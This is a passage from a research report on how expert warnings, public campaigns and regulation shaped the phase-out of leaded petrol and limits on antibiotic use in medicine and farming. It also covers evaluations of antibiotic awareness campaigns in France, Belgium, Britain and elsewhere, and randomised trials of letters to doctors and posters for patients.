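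The last ten countries took another decade to stop using leaded petrol. In 2010 Innospec, by then thought to be the only remaining maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in a British court to bribing Indonesian officials to buy it. De Jong explained that a refinery with a stockpile had a reason to keep drivers using leaded petrol. By 2016 only Algeria, Yemen and Iraq still used it. Algeria, the last of them, stopped in 2021 when its refinery used up its stock.

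### Countries that acted without a campaign

Germany cut lead earlier than Britain and with less controversy. It limited lead in petrol to 0.40 grams a litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain also decided in 1971 to reduce lead, but planned to take until 1976 to reach 0.40 and then postponed that target. It did not choose 0.15 until 1981. Haigh says that both governments first acted on scientific advice, without much public pressure.

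A large cut in lead did not require a campaign. Germany reduced the lead in its petrol by three-quarters, from about 0.60 grams a litre, before Britain's best-known campaign had begun. Public awareness may still have mattered there. German newspapers had reported the health dangers of leaded petrol in the 1960s, when comparable British articles were about smog, and the environment was already a prominent issue in German politics. German officials may have acted partly because they expected voters to approve.

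Haigh suggests that Britain was slower than Germany because of its additive plant. If that is right, CLEAR was valuable because it overcame resistance that was weaker in Germany. The United States also had a powerful additive industry, but GM's need for unleaded petrol set the car industry against it. Britain had no carmaker pushing in the same way in 1983, and the campaign supplied some of that pressure instead.

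## Warnings and rules on antibiotics since 1945

In 1947 Britain restricted penicillin on expert advice and without a public campaign, much as Germany later restricted lead. In 1953 Parliament let farmers feed the drug to healthy pigs. Later governments restricted farm antibiotics again, partly because of new evidence about resistance and partly because of public fear, much of which was about food safety in general.

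### Fleming's warning and the Penicillin Act

At the end of his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, on 11 December 1945, Alexander Fleming warned that once anyone could buy the drug in a shop, "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself" and make his microbes resistant (Fleming, 1945). He imagined a man who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat and infects his wife, who then dies because the drug no longer works. In the passage reprinted in ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics*, Fleming noted that microbes easily became resistant in the laboratory and had already occasionally done so in patients.

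Britain already required a prescription for penicillin, but only because the drug had been scarce. By February 1947 it was plentiful, and the MP Sir John Mellor asked why buying it without a prescription was still a crime. The government answered that experts, including Fleming, thought uncontrolled use would be dangerous (Hansard, 1947). In June the health minister, Aneurin Bevan, presented a bill to make the control permanent and named four advisers: Fleming, a professor of medicine, and the ministry's own advisers on venereal disease and pathology. They agreed unanimously that free sale would put public health in grave danger, because small doses over a long period would produce resistance (Hansard, 1947). Bevan did not want penicillin to become "the plaything of quacks" who would sell it in lipstick and waistbands.

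Bevan seems to have misunderstood the danger. He told MPs that people who took penicillin for years would become resistant to its benefits and find it useless when they needed an operation. In fact the bacteria become resistant, and they can spread to people who have never taken the drug. Two other MPs explained this correctly, citing resistant infections among troops. Most speakers were willing to trust the experts, so the bill did not depend on everyone understanding the science.

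No MP mentioned public pressure for the Penicillin Act in these two debates, which suggests that such pressure was not behind it. Santo Jeger, a doctor and MP, said the public instead demanded every new drug "for all sorts of purposes for which it is no use whatever". Another member recalled curing a sore throat in America with penicillin chewing gum. The Act also put little burden on producers, because it did not restrict exports or wholesale trade, and the MP whose constituency had the country's main penicillin factory welcomed it.

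### The American rule, and what the public knew

The United States made antibiotics prescription-only by 1953, two years after Congress first wrote the distinction between prescription and over-the-counter drugs into law. These dates come from *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023), a case study for the research group AI Impacts. Stewart thinks the American rule was based on the risk of resistance, but the evidence is an article by a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official that gives resistant strains as one of several reasons, along with wrong doses, allergic sensitisation and the overgrowth of other organisms. Stewart acknowledges that the size of Fleming's influence on the American decision is unclear.

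Stewart's main judgement is that Fleming's warning had a real but limited effect on the public and a clearer one on policymakers. The effect on policymakers is well supported for Britain, where ministers named Fleming in Parliament as a reason for the law. Stewart infers the effect on the public from Fleming's fame and the prominence of the Nobel lecture, since there are no surveys from the time to confirm it. Stewart considers it likely that more people knew about resistance, and fewer misused penicillin, than if Fleming had said nothing.

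Newspapers did carry warnings about misuse. The Press' *Sale of Penicillin* (1947), a short item in a New Zealand paper, told readers that the British controls would stop misuse from weakening the best weapon against infection. But manufacturers in the 1940s were also putting penicillin into snuff, lozenges and toothpaste, presumably expecting people to buy them. Far more people probably knew of penicillin's benefits than knew that their own misuse could make it less effective.

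### Penicillin for pigs

In 1949 researchers at the American drug company Lederle found that animals grew faster if their feed contained small amounts of antibiotic. In 1951 the United States allowed farmers to buy such feed without a prescription. Britain did the same for pigs and poultry in 1953, under the Therapeutic Substances (Prevention of Misuse) Act.

The historian Kirchhelle (2018) reports in *Swann Song* that Britain's health ministry warned that the whole purpose of the 1947 Act, which restricted penicillin, had been to prevent indiscriminate use. The agriculture minister privately called giving the drug to livestock a medical experiment, and one MP asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". But food was still rationed, imported feed was expensive, and people wanted more meat. Some experts told ministers that the risk to health was negligible. Most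 believed that resistance passed only from a bacterium to its descendants, so any problem would stay on the farm and fade once the farmer stopped using the drug.

Farmers had not demanded the change. British feeding trials had been disappointing, and their union was wary. Officials encouraged them, and Lederle offered free supplies and expert help. Sales of feed containing antibiotics then rose from about 69,000 tons in 1954 to 446,000 in 1959. By 1963 animals were consuming an estimated 44 per cent of Britain's antibiotics.

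The same warning about penicillin, from some of the same ministries, had much less influence in 1953 than in 1947. The main difference was what the government had to give up. Restricting penicillin for people in 1947 had meant doing without penicillin lipstick, but keeping it out of animal feed in 1953 seemed to mean higher meat prices.

### The Swann report

By 1960 the bacteriologist Herbert Williams Smith had shown that pigs and chickens fed antibiotics carried resistant bacteria, and that the people who looked after them often carried the same strains. The government set up a committee under Lord Netherthorpe, a former president of the farmers' union. When asked, Williams Smith could not prove that anyone had been harmed. In 1962 the committee recommended no change to the existing feeds, but said that any new antibiotic for feed should be one that doctors and vets did not need.

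Two developments then made the subject public. In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* attacked "factory farming", including its reliance on drugs, and hundreds of people wrote to the Observer about her articles. The next year the bacteriologists E. S. Anderson and Naomi Datta reported that salmonella from people and a pig could pass on resistance to several drugs at once, even to bacteria of another species, so resistance that began on a farm might spread beyond it. Anderson's laboratory had examined nine samples of one type of salmonella in the six months from November 1961, and none was resistant. In the same months of 1964–65, 784 of 800 samples were resistant. Investigators traced most of the resistant outbreaks to a calf dealer in Sussex, who sold calves with feeding kits full of antibiotics.

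Anderson cultivated journalists, and the press covered his findings widely. The government recalled the Netherthorpe committee in 1965, but the committee's second report, which called for a wider review, went unpublished for most of 1967 while ministries quarrelled over it. Late that year, 15 babies in Middlesbrough died of a resistant gut infection. Nobody proved that the infection came from a farm, but Kirchhelle found ministry minutes showing that officials became concerned when a BBC programme linked the deaths to farming, and that they hurriedly arranged a meeting.

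These minutes are strong evidence that publicity affected the timing. The committee under Michael Swann began work in July 1968, and 30 more babies died in Manchester hospitals before it reported in November 1969. It recommended removing penicillin and tetracyclines from growth-promoting feed. With an election coming, the agriculture minister quickly accepted this, and the ban took effect in 1971.

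Public pressure had much less influence on what the ban covered. Swann's distinction between drugs needed in medicine and other drugs was largely the 1962 compromise, extended to feeds already on sale. Farmers could switch to a permitted growth promoter or ask a vet for a prescription, on which the vet earned a 50 per cent markup. Anderson had done most to alarm the public, and campaigning had helped bring about the review, but he was not on the committee, partly because officials thought such an outspoken critic would make its findings look biased.

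Farm use of antibiotics kept growing after the ban. The Swann report estimated that British animals received 168 tons in 1967, and they received about 337 tons in 2016, even after recent reductions. Public interest faded in the 1970s, as Downs would have predicted, and left little of use behind. A new advisory committee had neither money nor power, and its parent committees agreed to disband it in the early 1980s. Swann's supporters had no law like the American ozone clause that they could enforce in court.

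### Sweden's farmers ask for a ban

In 1986 Sweden became the first country to ban all antibiotic growth promoters. The official justification was that they could increase resistance and make animals more vulnerable to salmonella. But a working group had concluded in 1977 that the feed additives then in use, though they could increase resistance, would have a negligible impact because the bacteria they mainly affected were thought not to pass it on, according to *Antimicrobial feed additives* (Statens offentliga utredningar, 1997), a government inquiry's report. The group also noticed that consumers disliked additives of every kind.

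The Federation of Swedish Farmers asked for a ban in 1984. In 1981 a newspaper series had attacked chemicals and drugs in farming, and the federation feared losing consumers' trust. In *Four decades without antibiotics in animal feed*, an article from the Swedish agricultural university SLU, a farmer recalls that some of the larger pig producers were upset and voted against the proposal. Farmers who had already improved their animals' conditions had a commercial reason to support it. Waluszewski, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Who pays for the cost of change?*, report that the most committed farmers wanted a law because a voluntary policy would put them at a disadvantage against neighbours who kept using the drugs.

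It is uncertain how many ordinary shoppers were worried. In the lecture *Sverige och förbuden mot tillväxtbefrämjande antibiotika* (2019), Nordéus, a vet and agricultural historian, asks whether the pressure came from consumers or the media and leaves the question open. Nordéus adds that growth promoters were apparently not the most important issue in the debate but may have been the easiest to deal with, because a ban was simple to explain and would reduce production only slightly. Farmers were acting on what they expected consumers to do, as politicians do under "rational anticipation". That would give public opinion a large influence even if few people knew what a growth promoter was.

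Pig farmers had more problems than they had expected. In the first year, deaths among piglets after weaning rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and the survivors took five or six days longer to reach 25 kilograms. Chicken producers, who had prepared for two years, coped much better. Mainly by changing the feed and improving hygiene, they replaced about 2,000 kilograms of one antibiotic in 1987 with 100 kilograms of penicillin in 1988. However, they still used a parasite drug that also suppresses bacteria. Total antibiotic use in Swedish animals in 2001 was 34 per cent of its 1984 level, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

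For years, shoppers did not reward Swedish farmers for using fewer antibiotics. After Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, shops sold cheap pork from countries that still used growth promoters, without telling customers about the difference. Swedish production fell from 4 million pigs a year to 2.6 million. In 2014 the Swedish media reported that most Danish pigs carried MRSA, a resistant bacterium, and supermarkets began to promote Swedish meat. Swedish pork's share of the market rose from about 65 to 85 per cent, even though it cost 10 to 15 per cent more than the EU average. Shops caused some of this rise by also changing the rules for their own brands, but it suggests that people will pay for lower antibiotic use when labels identify the meat.

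### Denmark and the European Union

In Denmark, vets were the first to raise the problem of antibiotic overuse. They discussed it at their annual meeting in 1994, including the large profits that many of them made from selling antibiotics to farmers, and a journalist made the discussion public. Soon afterwards, Danish microbiologists found that healthy pigs and poultry carried bacteria resistant to vancomycin, an important hospital drug. The likely cause was avoparcin, a chemically similar growth promoter. In 1995 the government banned avoparcin and stopped vets from profiting from antibiotic sales.

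The laboratory finding explains the government's choice of that drug better than the press's involvement does. Norway banned avoparcin the same year, after research findings had alarmed vets, officials and the farmers' meat cooperative. Norwegian slaughterhouses then paid less for pigs from farms that did not comply. The Norwegians had aimed to cut antibiotic use by 25 per cent in five years and did so in two. Waluszewski and colleagues point out that about 60 per cent of Norwegian farmers' revenue comes from state support, which presumably made the change easier to afford.

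Denmark exported about 90% of its pigs and could not easily raise prices. Its producers voluntarily gave up growth promoters by 2000, but then used more antibiotics to prevent disease in newly weaned piglets. In 2023 antibiotic sales for food animals, adjusted for the size of the livestock population, were 2.1 milligrams per kilogram in Norway, 10.6 in Sweden and 34.1 in Denmark, compared with a European average of 73.9. The ranking fits the view that costs matter, though three countries are too few to prove it.

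Sweden had joined the EU with a temporary exemption and would have had to readmit growth promoters unless the rest of the EU changed its rules. Its officials lobbied other governments, and its 1997 inquiry concluded that the benefits of growth promoters did not outweigh their risks. In Farmers Weekly's *NOAH doubts Swedes’ motives for antibiotic ban* (1998), the British animal-medicines trade body NOAH suggested that Sweden was trying to protect its high-cost farms. NOAH had sales to protect, but it had a point. Swedish farmers did want their competitors to follow the same rules, though that does not make the evidence on resistance wrong.

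The EU banned avoparcin in 1997 and four more growth promoters soon afterwards, and in 2003 it voted to end the rest by 2006. The bans followed a food scare about a different hazard. In 1996 the British government acknowledged that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, and European consumers lost confidence in meat and its regulators. Kirchhelle says Britain, which had blocked reform under earlier governments, supported the first EU bans under the new Labour government to restore trust in British farming. Nordéus considers the overhaul of European food safety and developments in other member states decisive. Veterinary evidence identified the drugs to ban, and the scare made governments more willing to act on that evidence. Like the Americans who wanted cleaner air in 1970, Europeans did not need to know about the specific hazard to help bring about a rule against it.

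### American companies and the rules of 2017

The United States acted decades after Britain. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning penicillin and most uses of tetracyclines in animal feed, but Congress asked for more research and the proposals lapsed. American consumers had worried mainly about traces of drugs in their food, while the British had come to associate factory farms with resistance. This difference may help explain the delay, although American farm and drug companies were also powerful opponents of restrictions.

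In December 2013 the FDA asked drug companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion, and they agreed. The change took full effect in January 2017, together with a rule that farmers needed a vet's authorisation to use these drugs in feed. In March 2015 McDonald's said that within two years its American restaurants would stop using chicken raised with antibiotics important to human medicine, and Tyson Foods, a large chicken producer, made a similar pledge the next month. Both companies evidently thought customers cared, but they also knew federal restrictions were coming.

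The FDA reported that sales of medically important antibiotics for food animals fell by 33 per cent between 2016 and 2017. The companies' pledges can explain only a little of this fall, because they mostly concerned chicken. Chickens accounted for about 6 per cent of these sales in 2016, and cattle and pigs for about 80 per cent. The pledges may have had more effect earlier, since sales fell by 14 per cent between 2015 and 2016. Sales rose by 9 per cent in 2018. Vets could still authorise antibiotics to prevent disease, a loophole that Danish farmers had also used.

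### The UN declaration of 2024

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding political declaration on resistance. Its main target is to reduce deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10 per cent by 2030, from a baseline of 4.95 million in 2019. The baseline includes everyone who died with a resistant infection, whether or not an effective drug would have saved them. Researchers attribute 1.27 million of those deaths directly to resistance.

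Limits on farm use again proved hard to agree on. An early draft called for a cut of at least 30 per cent in the antimicrobials used in agriculture by 2030. The final text calls only for countries to try to reduce the amount "meaningfully", which gives no clear standard for judging whether a government has failed.

The declaration also set a target for at least 60 per cent of countries to have funded national plans by 2030 and called for $100 million to help them. In WHO's 2026 survey, 22 per cent of countries had plans that were both funded and fully implemented, so the share with funded plans may be higher.

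## Public campaigns on antibiotics and what happened to prescribing

Doctors decide who gets most antibiotics, and they often prescribe them for colds, flu and coughs caused by viruses, which antibiotics cannot treat. Several governments have therefore run campaigns asking the public not to expect antibiotics for these illnesses. Prescribing fell considerably during the two best-known campaigns, in France and Belgium, but both also trained or advised doctors. Studies of campaigns that relied mainly on advertising suggest a much smaller reduction, of roughly 4 to 9 per cent. It is even harder to show that any campaign reduced antibiotic resistance.

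A campaign aimed at patients could plausibly change what doctors do. *Communication interventions to promote the public's awareness of antibiotics* (Burstein, Trajano and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which patients who expected antibiotics were three times as likely to receive them. Doctors were ten times as likely to prescribe antibiotics if they thought the patient expected them, and they often thought so when the patient had said nothing. These differences may be partly because sicker patients both expect antibiotics and need them.

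### The French campaign

In 1997 France used 36.5 daily doses of antibiotics per 1,000 people per day outside hospitals, compared with 13.6 in Germany, according to *Outpatient Antibiotic Use and Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pneumococci in France and Germany* (Harbarth, Albrich and Brun-Buisson, 2002). In 2002 the French national health insurer launched a campaign with the slogan "Les antibiotiques, c'est pas automatique" ("Antibiotics are not automatic"). The campaign ran every winter, focused on viral infections in young children, and aimed to cut antibiotic use by a quarter. Doctors received treatment guidelines and a rapid test that shows whether streptococcus bacteria are causing a sore throat, and many also had one-to-one teaching sessions.

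Sabuncu, David and colleagues (2009), in *Significant Reduction of Antibiotic Use in the Community after a Nationwide Campaign*, analysed 453 million prescriptions from insurance records. Doctors wrote 72.4 prescriptions per 100 people in an average winter before the campaign and 56.6 in the winter of 2006–07, a fall of 22 per cent. After adjusting for seasonal patterns and flu, the researchers estimated the reduction at 26.5 per cent, with a margin of error from 19.6 to 33.5. The adjusted estimate met the campaign's 25 per cent target, but the unadjusted fall did not.

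Fewer people go to the doctor in a winter with little flu, so the researchers adjusted for flu using weekly reports of patients with a sudden high fever, aching muscles and a cough or breathlessness. The adjustment made little difference, since the estimate without it was 27.0 per cent. The statistical link between flu and prescriptions became 45 per cent weaker after the campaign began, which suggests that doctors were prescribing fewer antibiotics for viral infections.

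Antibiotic use showed no clear change in summer, when the campaign was not running. If the decline had happened because drug companies were promoting antibiotics less, prescriptions would probably have fallen in summer too. The seasonal pattern is good evidence that the programme had an effect, but it does not show whether the advertising or the work with doctors was responsible.

### Interrupted time series

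The French researchers used a method called *interrupted time series*. It uses the figures from before a campaign to predict what would have happened without it, and treats the gap between the prediction and the actual figures as the campaign's effect. In this invented example, a town starts a campaign before the fifth winter:

| Winter | Prescriptions per 100 people | Expected from the earlier trend |
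|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | – |
| 2 | 78 | – |
| 3 | 76 | – |
| 4 | 74 | – |
| 5 | 66 | 72 |
| 6 | 64 | 70 |
| 7 | 62 | 68 |
| 8 | 60 | 66 |

The average number of prescriptions fell 18 per cent, from 77 before the campaign to 63 afterwards. But prescriptions were already falling by two each winter, and would have averaged 69 without the campaign. The campaign therefore reduced the average from 69 to 63, or by about 9 per cent.

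Sabuncu and colleagues had only two winters of earlier data, too few to establish a trend. They assumed in their model that, without the campaign, use would have stayed at its 2000–2002 level apart from seasonal swings and short-term fluctuations. Under the same assumption, the estimated effect of the invented campaign would be the full 18 per cent. They cite an earlier study that found no significant decline in French use between 1992 and 2000, so a long-standing downward trend is unlikely, but a decline could have begun around 2000.

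### What else could have reduced French prescribing

Even a perfect prediction cannot separate the effects of several changes that happened at once, but differences between age groups offer some clues. Prescriptions fell most, by 36 per cent, among children aged 6 to 15, the group for which the campaign promoted the sore-throat test. Among children under six, the campaign's main target, prescriptions barely changed in the first two winters but had fallen by 30 per cent by the fifth. Sabuncu and colleagues suggest that parents and doctors needed repeated campaigns to overcome their reluctance, though another cause that began later could also explain the delay.

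The vaccine against pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, may also have reduced prescribing, because children who get fewer infections need fewer antibiotics. Sabuncu and colleagues think it explains little of the fall in French prescribing, since doctors there did not use it widely until the end of 2006. It may explain more of the later decline. A 2024 review, *Assessment of global antimicrobial resistance campaigns conducted to improve public awareness*, covers an evaluation that continued to 2010 and attributes the larger reductions among children to the vaccine. The effects of vaccination and campaigns are also hard to separate in the United States. *Outpatient antibiotic prescribing in the United States* (Lee, Reveles and colleagues, 2014) notes that the American decline coincided with both national educational campaigns and routine vaccination of infants.

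Some evidence suggests that both families and doctors changed their behaviour. In a French study of patients under 18, consultations fell by about a quarter, from 14.1 million in 2001 to 10.4 million in 2010, while antibiotic prescriptions halved. Prescriptions fell more than consultations because doctors prescribed antibiotics at a smaller share of visits. Fewer visits could mean that parents had learned to wait out a cold, or that children were ill less often.

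In *Antibiotics Are Not Automatic Anymore*, a commentary on the French results, Huttner and Harbarth (2009) think the campaign probably did cause the fall. They note that the evaluation has no data on how many people noticed the campaign, or on whether patients and doctors knew more afterwards. The French figures therefore show what a large programme can achieve, but give little indication of how much of that depended on public awareness.

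### French use after the first five winters

Other French figures are less encouraging. *La consommation des antibiotiques en France de 2000 à 2020* (Hider-Mlynarz and Betansedi, 2023) uses sales data, measured in daily doses and including hospitals. Use fell by 22 per cent from 2000 to 2004, stayed roughly level from 2005 to 2016, and fell by another 8.5 per cent by 2019, when it was 20 per cent below its 2000 level. The two falls alone would have left it 29 per cent below, so it must have risen by about 12 per cent between them.

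The French medicines agency, ANSM (2023), dates the first fall to 2001–2004 and places it after the campaign. But the campaign began in 2002, so some of the fall may have come before it.

Winter prescriptions, by contrast, kept falling until at least 2006–07. Prescription counts and sales measured in standard daily doses can differ because the standard dose is based on an adult weighing 70 kilograms, so a prescription for a toddler adds little to the sales total. A campaign that mainly affects children will therefore look more successful in a count of prescriptions. Sales figures also include the summer, when prescribing barely changed.

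Antibiotic use in France fell by 19 per cent in 2020, almost as much as it had over the previous two decades. Santé publique France's *Antibiotic prescriptions and consumption in the outpatient sector are on the rise* attributes the drop in prescriptions to lockdowns, fewer medical visits and fewer infections. By 2024 use had returned to about its 2019 level, and France was the second-highest user in Europe.

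Prescriptions then fell by 13.9 per cent in 2025, to 741 per 1,000 people, according to official figures reported in *Antibiotiques en France* (Ahanto, 2026). The national target is 650 by 2027. Doctors started fewer courses of treatment, rather than prescribing shorter ones.

In November 2026 the health insurer revived its old slogan, adding the word "vraiment" ("really"). According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les antibiotiques, c'est pas automatique*, the campaign also tries to explain why and when antibiotics are necessary, because knowing the principle is not enough. This fits the record since 2005, as antibiotic use crept back up even though the slogan was famous.

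### Belgium, Sweden and Britain

Belgium also ran mass-media campaigns every year, and prescriptions fell by 36 per cent between 1999–2000 and 2006–07, according to Huttner and Harbarth. Measured in daily doses, the reduction was only 12.1 per cent by 2007 and still 12.6 per cent in 2018, according to the 2024 review. Both figures could be right if each prescription contained about a third more medicine. The smaller figure may matter more for resistance, since it better reflects how much antibiotic people took.

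Belgian doctors also received feedback on their own prescribing, so the Belgian results can't isolate the effect of advertising either. The Belgian campaign cost only about €400,000 a year. The French one cost €500 million over six years, roughly 200 times as much per year for six times the population, but France still saved more on antibiotics than it spent on the campaign.

Sweden reduced antibiotic sales by 20 per cent between 1995 and 2004 through a national programme that had no public campaign. A government can evidently cut use by working with doctors alone, even where use is already low. Campaigns could still speed up the reduction in countries such as France, where patients may have been more used to receiving antibiotics.

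British campaigns did more to raise recognition and knowledge than to change behaviour. In 2008 a national campaign told people that antibiotics do not work on colds and flu. More people recognised the posters afterwards, but attitudes did not change significantly, even on colds and flu, and neither did the amount of antibiotics people said they took. About 71 per cent recognised a later campaign, Keep Antibiotics Working, compared with 24 per cent for the 2008 campaign. Knowledge and concern also increased, but these findings do not show that antibiotic use fell.

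Another British scheme, Antibiotic Guardian, asked people to make a pledge online. Those who pledged knew much more about antibiotics than the general public, as one would expect of volunteers, and 44.5 per cent said they had learned something. But when researchers interviewed some of the pledgers, few could fully recall their pledges.

In *The Consequences of AMR Education and Awareness Raising*, Marco Haenssgen and colleagues (2018) studied an educational activity for villagers in rural Laos. It improved their understanding of drug resistance but had little effect on their attitudes, and the evidence on behaviour was sparse and mixed. The activity may have led people to get more antibiotics from official clinics. Advice to see a doctor before taking antibiotics can have that effect if the doctor prescribes freely.

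### Campaigns with comparison areas

Some researchers compared places that had a campaign with similar places that did not. Burstein and colleagues list several American studies of this kind that did not assign areas at random:

| Place and years | What researchers measured | Change with campaign | Change without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver and Boulder, Colorado, 1996–98 | Antibiotics for adults with acute bronchitis | −26% | −5% |
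| Denver, Colorado, 2000–01 | Antibiotics for adults with acute bronchitis | −24% | −10% nearby, −6% further away |
| Knox County, Tennessee, 1997–98 | Antibiotics per child under 15 | −19% | −8% |
| Rural Alaska, 1998–99 | Antibiotic courses per person | −31% | −9.5% |

Prescribing fell in all the comparison areas too, though by much less. However, the list includes only studies that found a benefit, and every one of these programmes also educated doctors or other health workers. In the first Colorado study, for example, households received leaflets, and doctors attended meetings on how to treat bronchitis and how to say no to patients.

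A third Colorado study comes closer to testing public advertising. In 2002–03 campaigners put up outdoor advertisements across Denver, while doctors received little more than postcards, office materials and stethoscope clips. Antibiotic use among members of local health plans fell by 8.8 per cent. Burstein and colleagues count this as a success relative to the comparison area, but do not give that area's figure, so the campaign's effect could be smaller than 8.8 per cent.

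European results are more modest. An Italian campaign that used local media reduced prescribing by 4.3 per cent compared with areas without it, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 7.1. In Greece, local health workers taught parents in two-hour sessions, and antibiotic use followed the same trend as in the rest of the country. A Canadian programme cut use by 5.8 per cent over three years compared with a forecast, rather than with another area, but it also offered courses for doctors and pharmacists.

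These effects are far smaller than the falls in France and Belgium, probably in part because the French and Belgian figures include changes that would have happened anyway. But those campaigns also ran for many more winters, in countries with high antibiotic use, and national publicity may change what people consider normal in a way that a few months of local advertising cannot. Studies that use comparison areas can also underestimate an effect if people in those areas see the same advertisements.

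### What the systematic reviews found

Researchers have reviewed these studies several times, with different rules about what to include. *The effectiveness of interventions to improve the public’s antimicrobial resistance awareness*, by Price, Gozdzielewska and colleagues, covers only the public's knowledge and behaviour, and excludes prescribing as doctors' behaviour. Of its 20 studies, 17 found a significant improvement in at least one outcome. Only six showed a clear improvement in behaviour, and nine showed a change in knowledge or attitudes alone. In two, people ended up with beliefs or habits more likely to promote resistance. The results were most promising for schoolchildren and parents and less clear for the general public.

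Awareness could influence prescribing by making it easier for doctors to refuse antibiotics, since parents who know the reason for a refusal are less likely to argue. In an American study, the share of parents who had expected an antibiotic for their child and not received one fell from 14 to 9 per cent where the campaign ran, and rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a comparison area. Fewer parents in the campaign area also took their child to another doctor after a refusal.

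Burstein and colleagues found 29 American programmes. Of the 22 that measured prescribing, 73 per cent reported a reduction. Programmes that educated patients but not doctors improved knowledge, but none was shown to reduce prescribing. Few programmes took this approach, so these results do not prove that informing patients alone is useless.

The 2024 review is the broadest, covering 41 studies of 30 campaigns or other programmes from around the world. Fourteen evaluations found a significant improvement in their main measure. Ten of those campaigns focused on a particular type of infection, usually coughs and colds, and many of the successful ones used television or involved health workers. The review also cites a pooled estimate that European campaigns reduced antibiotic use by 1.3 to 5.6 daily doses per 1,000 people per day, equal to 6 to 25 per cent of French use in 2024.

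The range is wide because most of the studies are weak. Only two of the 41 were experiments, and five used designs such as comparison areas. Most of the others used surveys or followed trends over time. In Price's review, just nine of the 20 studies met basic design standards, and the risk of bias was generally high even in those. Many researchers asked people what they had done, and someone who has just learned that antibiotics don't cure colds may be embarrassed to admit taking them for one. Failed campaigns may also be missing from the literature. Huttner and Harbarth mention disappointing results from Greece, Spain, England and Australia, and say that little of that data had been published.

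### From lower use to lower resistance

The French campaign coincided with a fall in resistance. Between 2001 and 2006, the share of pneumococcus samples resistant to penicillin fell from 47 to 32 per cent, and the share resistant to macrolides, another group of antibiotics, fell from 49 to 36 per cent. If the vaccine was not in wide use until the end of 2006, it came too late to explain most of this. But Huttner and Harbarth think the effects of the campaign and the vaccine are difficult to separate. Iceland also reported lower antibiotic use and less penicillin resistance after a campaign in the 1990s.

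By contrast, three of the American programmes that Burstein and colleagues reviewed tried to reduce resistance in pneumococcus, and all three failed. They were much smaller than a national campaign, and people could still catch resistant bacteria from neighbouring towns.

A nationwide restriction on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin gives a better idea of how quickly resistance responds to changes in use. According to *Antimicrobial Stewardship*, a review of efforts to use antibiotics more carefully, the share of *E. coli* bacteria in urine samples that were not susceptible to this family of drugs fell from 12 to 9 per cent during the restriction, then rose again as soon as use increased. The restriction was an order to doctors, but a public campaign would presumably face the same problem, since any benefit might disappear once people went back to their old habits.

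Resistance can also get worse while antibiotic use falls. French prescriptions were 23 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2015. Yet between 2020 and 2025, bacteria that can destroy carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics, rose from 1.7 to 8.4 per 10,000 in samples tested outside hospitals. In hospitals, their incidence reached four times the national limit. England also has more than 400 resistant infections a week despite a fall in use, according to Euronews' *Plus de 400 infections résistantes par semaine en Angleterre* (2026).

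Using fewer antibiotics may still have helped, because resistance might have risen faster otherwise. But resistant bacteria also pass from person to person, so the French health agency's 2026 advice included better handwashing outside hospitals and safer disposal of human waste inside them. Neither measure depends on patients knowing when to take antibiotics.

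## Randomised trials of information and persuasion

The French and Belgian campaigns combined advertising with work on doctors, so it is unclear how much of the fall in prescribing came from informing the public. Randomised trials can separate these influences, though only on a small scale. Doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics when they are compared with their colleagues or have to justify a prescription. In a large English trial, posters and leaflets for patients made no difference to prescribing. The best climate messages raise belief and policy support by two or three points on a 100-point scale. Attempts to change what people do at home have mostly had small effects.

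### What random assignment settles

Random assignment deals with the main weakness of the campaign evaluations, because both groups live through the same flu season and the same national news.

An American pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested three computer-based ways of discouraging doctors from prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections. Patients whose infections did not call for antibiotics got them at 24.7 per cent of visits in the year before the trial and 5.2 per cent during it. In a before-and-after study, the measures would have appeared to cut this prescribing by about four-fifths, but the randomised comparison found no statistically significant effect from any of the three. The pilot was small enough to miss a modest effect. All the doctors had also completed an educational module, which may have helped, but the trial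 had no group without it.

Randomised trials of information miss any effect on a whole society. They are also usually short, and participants receive only a leaflet, a video or an email.

By 2014, English patients, including those in the comparison group, had been hearing about the misuse of antibiotics for years. A trial of one more leaflet measures only what that leaflet adds, which could be nothing even if the earlier warnings had a large effect.

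### Letters to doctors, posters for patients

For *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016) chose 1,581 general practices in England from the top fifth of prescribers in each area and randomly assigned 791 of them to get a letter from the Chief Medical Officer, Sally Davies. In September 2014 she wrote to 3,227 family doctors at those practices, telling them that their practice prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80 per cent of practices in their area. She suggested that they advise patients on looking after themselves, offer delayed prescriptions and discuss the matter with colleagues, and she enclosed a leaflet to use with patients.

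Over the next six months, the practices that got the letter averaged 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, after adjustment for age, sex and past prescribing. The others averaged 131.3, so the letter reduced the rate by 3.3 per cent. This amounted to about 73,000 fewer items, and printing and postage cost six pence per item avoided. The effect was clear only for penicillins and macrolides, which doctors often prescribe needlessly for coughs and sore throats. The gap between the groups largely closed in April 2015, just after the remaining practices received their own letters. Hallsworth and colleagues took this as confirmation that the letter worked, although the gap would also have narrowed if the effect of the first letter had faded.

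The same trial tested information for patients. In December the researchers reassigned the practices at random, and 777 of them received posters and leaflets for their waiting and consulting rooms. The message was that taking antibiotics when you don't need them makes them less likely to work when you do. The researchers hoped patients would then put less pressure on doctors. From December to March, practices with the posters averaged 135.0 items per 1,000 patients and those without them 134.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 0.2 per cent to an increase of 1.6 per cent, so the posters are unlikely to have had even a tenth of the letter's effect.

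The trial is strong evidence against posters in surgeries, but weaker evidence against public campaigns in general. Somebody reading a poster in a waiting room has already decided to see a doctor, while a television advertisement might have persuaded them to stay at home. The trial also covered only high-prescribing practices, where the doctors' habits may have mattered more than what patients wanted.

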